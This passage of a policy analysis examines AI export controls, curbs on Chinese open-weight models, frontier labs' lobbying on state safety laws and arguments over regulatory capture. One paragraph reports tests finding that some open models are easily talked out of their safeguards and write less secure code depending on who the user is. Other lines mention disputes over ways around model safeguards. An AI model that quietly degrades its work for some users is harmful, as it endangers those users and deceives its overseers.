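Khawam concluded in September that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints, such as chips, hosted services and business transactions, where someone has to ship, sell or supply something. The record supports this view. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export control on the weights of certain closed models, but it excluded published weights, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the framework that included this control, stating that it "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*.

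The order of 12 June was much harsher, and it applied to a closed developer. It required a licence before any foreign person, even inside the United States, could use Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it had to shut the models down for everyone. Published weights would have been beyond the order's reach, so this kind of export control puts closed companies at a disadvantage to open ones, the reverse of what the critics fear.

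The November rule addresses the kind of access that Kratsios alleged. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence for covered chips if it gives Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Most shipments of advanced chips to Thailand and four other countries also need a licence. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, praised the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). The rule also raises costs for the developers of the strongest open models, so Anthropic gains commercially from a policy it supports on security grounds. But it is much easier to defend than a ban, because it leaves every existing model available to American users and doesn't require anyone to establish who copied whom.

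The bills on government purchasing are narrow in that they cover only the government's choice of its own software, but their definitions are broad. The China FIREWALL Act could stop an American firm from selling the government a product built on a Chinese model. The Senate provision covers models "substantially derived" from the restricted ones, including through distillation. Under that wording, an American developer that trained partly on Qwen's answers might lose defence customers, and large contractors might then require every supplier to prove it had not done the same. This would first affect the independent developers whom open-source advocates worry about. It would help to define "substantially" clearly and to put the burden of proof on the government.

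Beijing may restrict Chinese open models more than Washington has. On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists thresholds that include training with 10^26 operations and a size of two trillion parameters, which K3 exceeds at 2.8 trillion. The draft does not cover hosted services. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters had to start registering transfers immediately, and that it is still unclear what counts as exporting a model. If publishing weights counts, the supply of free Chinese models could shrink without any American ban.

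### Sacks, Ball and the art of the hint

The frankest public discussion of the commercial side began with a post by Dean Ball, who had argued for regulating companies instead of models. Ball had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He started at OpenAI on 6 July, according to FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026), ten days before K3 appeared.

In his reflections on K3, Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", saying they discourage investment in AI. He predicted that the Trump administration would eventually settle on creating regulatory risk around Chinese models as "their best strategy", according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). He thought little of a ban and instead described agencies issuing soft guidance that hinted the models might contain backdoors, after which regulated companies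 would drop them without being told to. "It needn't be that well justified," he wrote, as quoted by AI News (2026).

David Sacks replied that he couldn't tell whether Ball was confessing to a strategy of regulatory capture or predicting one, and objected either way. Ball then wrote that he had not meant to recommend such "ill-justified soft-law discouragement". Shopifreaks' *OpenAI strategy lead pushes for regulatory pressure on Chinese open-weight models* (2026), relaying TechCrunch's reporting, presents Ball's statement as a retraction of something he had advocated.

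Ball's words read more like a prediction. He was describing what the administration would decide, and the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office had already considered an advisory of this kind in 2025. OpenAI also signed the letter supporting open weights about a week later. Still, Ball worked for a company that would profit if the prediction came true, and he showed little disapproval of the method until people complained.

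Sacks was right about the method, whoever intended it. A bank might save some money by using a Chinese model, but its compliance staff would have to explain the choice to an examiner who had read the warning, so most banks would choose another model. The warning would be harder to challenge in court than a rule, and no agency would have to show that the danger was real. Stout calls this protectionism without the usual burden of proof. In a trade case, an American company would have to show that Chinese developers sold below cost and injured the industry. A claim of stolen trade secrets could go to the International Trade Commission, which can block infringing imports.

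Some warnings would be justified. Independent tests have found that Chinese open models are much easier than American ones to hijack or talk out of their safeguards, and that several write less secure code depending on who the user is. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October policy brief, cites this work. An advisory that named the model, described the flaw and let others repeat the test would let a bank check the claim and still use a Chinese model that passed. The common worry about data reaching China is separate because it depends on who runs the server, and a company can run open weights on its own servers.

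### An antitrust exemption, and its price

The leading labs have also asked Congress for an antitrust "safe harbor", which would protect them from liability when they cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to refuse the same customer, that customer could accuse them of a boycott. Sharing the payment details of suspected fraudsters is much less risky, but a cautious lawyer may still advise against it.

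Anthropic's point about weakly protected services is the best argument for an exemption, because a network of false accounts that one company bans can reappear at another the next day. But if the companies share a blacklist, a startup that one of them wrongly flags could lose access to every leading model at once, and some of those startups will be their competitors. The exemption could also expand from sharing threat data to the agreement to slow development that Sacks called a cartel. Congress could limit it to evidence of fraud and attacks, exclude prices and release plans, and give banned customers a quick appeal to someone outside the companies.

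The Manhattan Institute's brief proposes that, in return for the exemption, labs should have to release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. It argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are voluntary and too irregular to plan around. The closed labs don't release even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. With regular releases, many companies could host the same American model and push its price towards the cost of the computing.

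Tying the exemption to open releases would give smaller companies something in return for closer cooperation among the largest ones, and it would not burden developers that already publish their weights. But permission to share evidence of fraud is probably worth much less to a closed lab than the revenue it would lose by giving away a capable model, so most labs would refuse. The public would then lose whatever protection the sharing provides. Labs would accept if the exemption covered more of their conduct, but that would pose a greater risk to competition. A narrow exemption without this condition may therefore be the better law, with open releases encouraged by other means, such as public money for developers that publish.

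## What do the leading labs' lobbying and its results show?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and leading companies lobbied on all three. That is enough evidence to test the claim that those companies write the rules. The test needs a stricter definition of "capture" than critics tend to use, since they often apply the word to any law that a large company likes.

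### How companies influence AI policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as policy that harms the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. A good law that a company wanted therefore isn't capture. The definition also covers lobbying to weaken rules, which the popular version of the charge leaves out.

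The study rests mainly on 17 anonymous interviews from early 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, most of them American. Nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models took part. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials discuss, came up in 15 interviews. Ordinary advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13, and influence over academic research in 10. "Information management", or withholding facts and releasing only flattering ones, came up in 9.

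Lab security is vulnerable to agenda-setting and information management because few people outside the leading companies have ever guarded a frontier model. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the general problem that lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn to those who have it, which in this industry means the dominant companies. Companies also published their own safety policies before any law required them, and one of Wei's experts thought such announcements essentially set the agenda for regulation.

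Most of the experts feared that industry would obtain weak rules or none, nearly the opposite of what Sacks feared. Only three discussed the effect on competition. One thought that AI companies weren't yet trying to build moats because they hadn't successfully commercialised their products, a reason that no longer holds. Another said that regulatory barriers to entry don't matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". A former congressional staffer came closest to the critics' view, suggesting that large companies may want their existing practices written into law. They would then avoid new spending while competitors had to reach the same level.

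These counts show what experts worried about, not how often companies succeeded. Most of the experts didn't think industry had already captured US AI policy. The lead author was a fellow at RAND, which also devised the security levels. The interviews predate all three state laws.

Later studies disagree about how much influence the companies have. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched news coverage of major AI events for signs of this influence. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, they found 27 patterns, and the companies' techniques resembled those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. These findings show how many techniques companies use, but not whether any law would have been different without them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*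 (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules that shield them from competitors, and have more often turned existing rules to their advantage.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. If companies captured agencies by flooding them with technical material, business comments should contain more of it. But for comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of capture. But comments are only the most public lobbying channel, and the study doesn't cover private meetings or negotiations over state bills. The paper also repeats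 political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule matching one group's wishes does not by itself prove capture.

### Where the four companies stood

The table shows the positions of four large developers on the main measures. A dagger marks opposition to a rule that a market leader should welcome if the capture theory is right. A dash means the company's own position is unclear.

| Measure | Duty to guard weights | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
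|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Yes | Asked for changes, then leaned in favour | Opposed† | Opposed† | Opposed |
| SB 53, California (2025) | Yes | Endorsed | Asked the governor to accept federal or EU commitments instead | Its trade group criticised the bill† | Welcomed the law once signed |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | Yes | Criticised the first version, supported the signed one | Supported the signed version | – | – |
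| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Yes | Supported | Supported | Its trade group opposed the bill† | – |
| Stronger Massachusetts bill (July 2026) | Dispute was about testing | Endorsed | Opposed† | Opposed† | – |
| Weaker Massachusetts bill (July 2026) | Dispute was about testing | – | Endorsed | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Yes | Has its own proposal with similar duties | Backs some provisions | Its trade group wants one national rule | Its trade group wants one national rule |

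SB 1047 is the hardest case for the theory to explain. Its release rule would have burdened open models most, yet OpenAI and Google, which sell access to closed models, opposed it. Their opposition doesn't show concern for open models, since the bill would also have exposed the two companies to lawsuits. Meta's opposition is easier to explain, because it was publishing its models' weights.

Illinois fits the charge better. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. In an article reposted on SoylentNews, Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, said that the bill's requirements mirror safety testing that leading companies already do voluntarily, and that the law sets a "baseline that every leading AI developer is expected to meet". This is almost exactly the motive that Wei's former staffer described. The article suggests that large firms may benefit from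 requirements that smaller ones would find harder to meet. But the law covers only large frontier developers, so the companies that would have to catch up are also very large.

Google is also hard to fit to the theory. Chamber of Progress, a trade group that counts Google and Apple among its members, opposed the Illinois bill. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, said that it "would force companies to expose sensitive systems to untested auditors". This is a reasonable security argument against a safety law, since an auditor with privileged access is another way into a developer's systems. The episode also shows how a company can resist a rule without doing so in its own name. Wei's interviewees said that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI and that larger members may have more control over the associations.

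Two Massachusetts bills openly divided the companies. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the state Senate's version would require independent reviews of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. The state would publish the findings but couldn't use them to halt development. Axios gave the interval as six months in the version that Anthropic endorsed. Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI preferred a uniform standard like the Illinois law, whose yearly audits mainly check whether a company follows its own safety rules. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared those audits to a car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. He also warned that frequent reviews would delay models that help defenders against hackers. The Information's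 *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Google sided with OpenAI.

A cartel of incumbents would have agreed on one of these bills. Anthropic's support could still be self-interested, but only if the reviews hurt its rivals more than they hurt Anthropic. OpenAI and Google can afford the reviews as easily as Anthropic can, so any advantage would have to come from something else, such as delaying a rival that releases models more often. OpenAI's position is closer to what worried Wei's experts, which was a large company steering legislators towards the milder rule.

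The dispute over the FRONTIER Act is partly about who should assess the largest developers. amuse on X, citing the Washington Examiner, reports that OpenAI's lobbyists back some of the bill's provisions, under which private assessors licensed by the government would do this. Representative Josh Gottheimer says that third-party audits aren't enough and wants mandatory government review instead. A company that chooses and pays its assessor has some influence over it, even when the government issues the licence, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to prefer the bill's approach. Safety advocates have no such reason, but Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that they favour outside audits too, as do the large developers.

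Little of this lobbying concerned the duty to guard weights. The companies argued mostly about lawsuits, outside testing, fines, and whether states or Congress should make the rules. One reason may be that the state laws let each company describe its own security, which places almost no burden on the leaders. A lab that wanted to use security rules against its rivals would have asked for stricter, more specific ones.

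### What the lobbying achieved

Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) quotes policy reporter Rebecca Kern as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed. Federal legislation modelled on those laws would therefore meet less resistance from industry. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, openly calls the strategy "reverse federalism", in which companies get similar laws through several states and these become a national standard before Congress acts. This is the kind of agenda-setting that Wei's experts described, and it seems to be working.

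New York's AI bill is an example of what such influence can change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after the legislature's leaders agreed to replace much of it with text modeled on California's law. The new text dropped the ban on deployment and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but kept the duty to describe protections for weights. California had made a similar change earlier, when SB 53 kept SB 1047's focus on weights but dropped its ban on release.

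In both states, industry pressure seems to have removed a release rule and left a mild security rule in place. The leading labs were not solely responsible, because open-source developers, universities and investors also fought SB 1047. Jack Clark of Anthropic criticised the first New York bill partly because its fines could hurt smaller companies, which doesn't fit with the company wanting to drive them out. If this is regulatory capture, it worked by weakening the law, at the expense of the people a stricter law would have protected. Small competitors also benefited from the weaker rules.

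The industry has also suffered defeats in its campaign for a single national AI rule, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In May 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. CCIA claims that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but the estimate comes from its own economist and depends on his assumptions about how fast people adopt AI.

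The companies also spend on elections, but not all on the same side. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In August 2025 the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million in commitments. The group then campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act, though OpenAI itself welcomed the signed law. Wei and colleagues found a similar inconsistency in 2024, when many companies that backed regulation in public were much less supportive in private.

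### The order that shut down Fable and Mythos

An export order from June 2026 is hard to reconcile with the view that Anthropic controls its regulators. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued it on 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, and it led the company to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, attributes the order to national security concerns and a disagreement over a way around the models' safeguards. The government lifted the controls on Mythos on 26 June and on Fable on 30 June, according to *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026).

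A captured government would hardly have shut down the leading company's best products. The order also helped competitors. Kahn writes that it showed customers the danger of relying on American closed models for anything essential, and that many more American companies began talking about open ones. Some critics of closed models did not welcome the ban. LeCun, who thinks closed source is a fundamental flaw, compared it to banning the printing press, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026).

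The episode doesn't disprove the broader charge against Anthropic. A company can win influence over one part of government while fighting another, and Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. Its descriptions of Mythos may also have helped prompt the order. Ng, who thought the export controls were a mistake, argued that a company makes such controls more likely when it markets its products by stressing their danger.

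The aftermath of the order deserves more attention from critics than the order itself. Kahn describes an unofficial licensing system with opaque rules that officials seemed to invent as they went along, and cites reports that the government was working with the leading labs on voluntary release standards. Anthropic announced a separate effort with the government to rate the severity of methods for bypassing a model's safeguards. It named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as its first partners and said others were welcome, but OpenAI was not among the first. Such a scale could decide which models the government leaves on the market. If a few large companies write it and smaller developers learn the result afterwards, the large companies will have more influence over release than they ever obtained from a state legislature.

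### A looser promise and a late signature

In February 2026, Anthropic made some of its safety commitments depend on what its rivals do. Provos reads this as support for the charge, and the timing, a few months before Anthropic's federal proposal, does look convenient. But a company trying to raise its rivals' costs benefits most when it has already paid those costs itself, and Anthropic was reducing what it had committed to spend. If a law later required those safeguards, Anthropic would have to pay for them too.

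The change fits Nevo's point about the cost of acting alone at least as well. It still weakens Anthropic's claim to leadership and gives legislators a reason not to rely on voluntary promises. It would be much stronger evidence for Provos's argument if Anthropic had spent less on security while asking governments to require more of others.

OpenAI's late signing of the July letter on open weights is also some evidence against the view that two closed labs are defending a shared market, especially since the letter defends distillation, which OpenAI has repeatedly complained about. OpenAI publishes an open model of its own, so its support may be genuine. But signing commits the company to nothing, and once hundreds of companies had signed, staying out exposed a company to criticism, as it did Anthropic.

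Four days after the date on that letter, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published another, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as well as Amodei and Clark. Within a few days, OpenAI as a company defended open release and its chief scientist asked for ways to control the pace of frontier development. These positions are compatible, but they show that OpenAI's stated priorities depend partly on who is speaking.

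### Who gets the strongest models

AI labs can also favour some customers without any law. Anthropic gave early access to Mythos to Project Glasswing, a coalition of companies that run or protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI has a similar scheme for vetted security researchers. A chosen partner can find and repair flaws in its own systems before hackers have an equally good model, while a small company outside the group has to wait.

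RUSI also sees a commercial advantage for labs that give the US government early access to their models. Early access can protect a company from competitors and help it win contracts, and the status of trusted partner may be worth more than the arrangement costs. In early June an executive order set up a voluntary scheme in which the government previews powerful models before any other partner. The threshold for which models it covers is classified, so outsiders can't check whether the government treats all developers alike. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union, whose AI Office can demand access to models under published legal powers.

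The labs have security reasons for tiered access, and RUSI accepts several of them. A developer can vet experts, give them versions with fewer safeguards, control the environment in which they work, and learn about a model's dangers before everybody has it. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages as early as 2019, citing the risk of misuse, when it had little commercial lead to protect. RUSI objects to the lack of accountability, because the companies set the tiers themselves and it is unclear what recourse a rejected applicant has.

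One way to tell whether a developer restricts access for security or to exclude competitors is to look at who gets access. If the motive is security, access should widen as the developer vets more people, and competitors should qualify on the same terms as anyone else. Glasswing has expanded, and its partners appear to include Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic. This is some evidence that the purpose isn't exclusion. But both are also important commercial partners, so a better test would be whether a small rival that applied and met the same conditions got access.

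The limits on using Fable 5 to build competing language models are harder to defend. Ng asked readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding customers to write competing software with its tools. Anthropic argued that helping others make advances in AI would be unsafe. That argument may have some merit if AI systems can soon speed up their own development, but Anthropic's own research with Claude poses the same danger. Anthropic set the limits without any involvement from legislators, and they protect its lead whatever the intention, because they let it do what they forbid its customers to do.

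RUSI also thinks that the government could capture the labs. Without a shared standard for access, each lab negotiates with Washington alone, and a company that the Pentagon has just labelled a supply-chain risk is in a weak position to refuse. The government could then shape what the labs sell and to whom. For small developers and foreign customers, this may be no better than the labs controlling the government.

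### What the critics gain

Wei and colleagues question whether some accusations of capture are sincere, especially when companies make them to serve their own interests. Their examples include LeCun, Andreessen Horowitz and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. All three had a stake in open models, as do the largest signatories of the July letter.

If capable models are free, customers have more money to spend on running them. Nvidia, which sells the chips, benefits when thousands of companies run their own models instead of buying from a few labs that can bargain over prices or use other chips. Microsoft rents out servers on which customers can run open models, so it has a reason to promote them despite its stake in OpenAI. Amazon also signed, although it has invested in Anthropic and sells access to Claude. According to Kahn's newsletter, Meta plans to sell spare computing capacity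 to other companies, which would give it a new reason to want open models widely used. Meta has also gained by giving its models away, which weakens rivals that charge for theirs.

Venture investors back startups that buy or adapt models, and cheap open models lower those startups' costs. In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz pledged to fund candidates who opposed "misguided regulatory policy". One of Wei's experts said that many politicians took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. LeCun no longer works for Meta, but he has founded AMI Labs, an open-source company that raised €1 billion this year. Sacks was a venture capitalist before he joined the government.

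Open developers also lobby for favourable wording. The French company Mistral, which has published several of its models, employed Cédric O, a former French minister, who pushed for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have covered the company. Wei's interviewees also mentioned efforts to widen the act's open-source exemption and to raise its computing threshold. An exemption for open models can be good policy, but a company that lobbies for one that benefits itself is doing what critics accuse Anthropic of doing.

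These interests don't prove the critics wrong any more than Anthropic's interests prove its warnings wrong. Nvidia would profit from open weights whether or not the letter's arguments are true. But legislators should treat a letter from 235 companies as the view of an industry group, much as they would treat a submission from the leading labs.

### How much should motive count?

A company's support for a rule is evidence that the rule is good only if the company is less likely to support bad rules than good ones. Suppose that half of all proposed rules are good for the public, and that one company supports 90 percent of the good ones and 80 percent of the bad ones because most of them suit its business. Its endorsement raises the chance that a rule is good from 50 percent to about 53 percent. If a second company supports 90 percent of the good rules but only 20 percent of the bad ones, its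 endorsement raises the chance to about 82 percent. An endorsement like the first company's should therefore count for very little, but it isn't evidence against the rule. A legislator who rejected every rule that Anthropic supported would still be letting Anthropic's positions determine policy.

Motive matters more when outsiders can't check the facts. Anyone can read a bill's thresholds and estimate who must comply, so it hardly matters who proposed them. But if a company says thieves are targeting its weights, or that a rival's model endangers the public, and only the company has seen the evidence, its interest in the outcome is a good reason to demand an independent check before acting. The same applies to open-model companies that say their releases are safe based on their own tests.

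Caution is also justified when legislators leave the details for later. Legislators debate a statute's text in public, but the FRONTIER Act would let a new official set the minimum requirements for weight security, and the people who know most about the subject work for the companies that must comply. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise inside government and civil society and requiring more openness about contacts with industry. Officials with their own security engineers could check whether a proposed control would stop thieves or merely describes what one company has already built.

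Outsiders could also compare the draft requirements with the final ones and with what each company asked for. Counting how often an agency cites a company's comments would be a poor substitute. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups.
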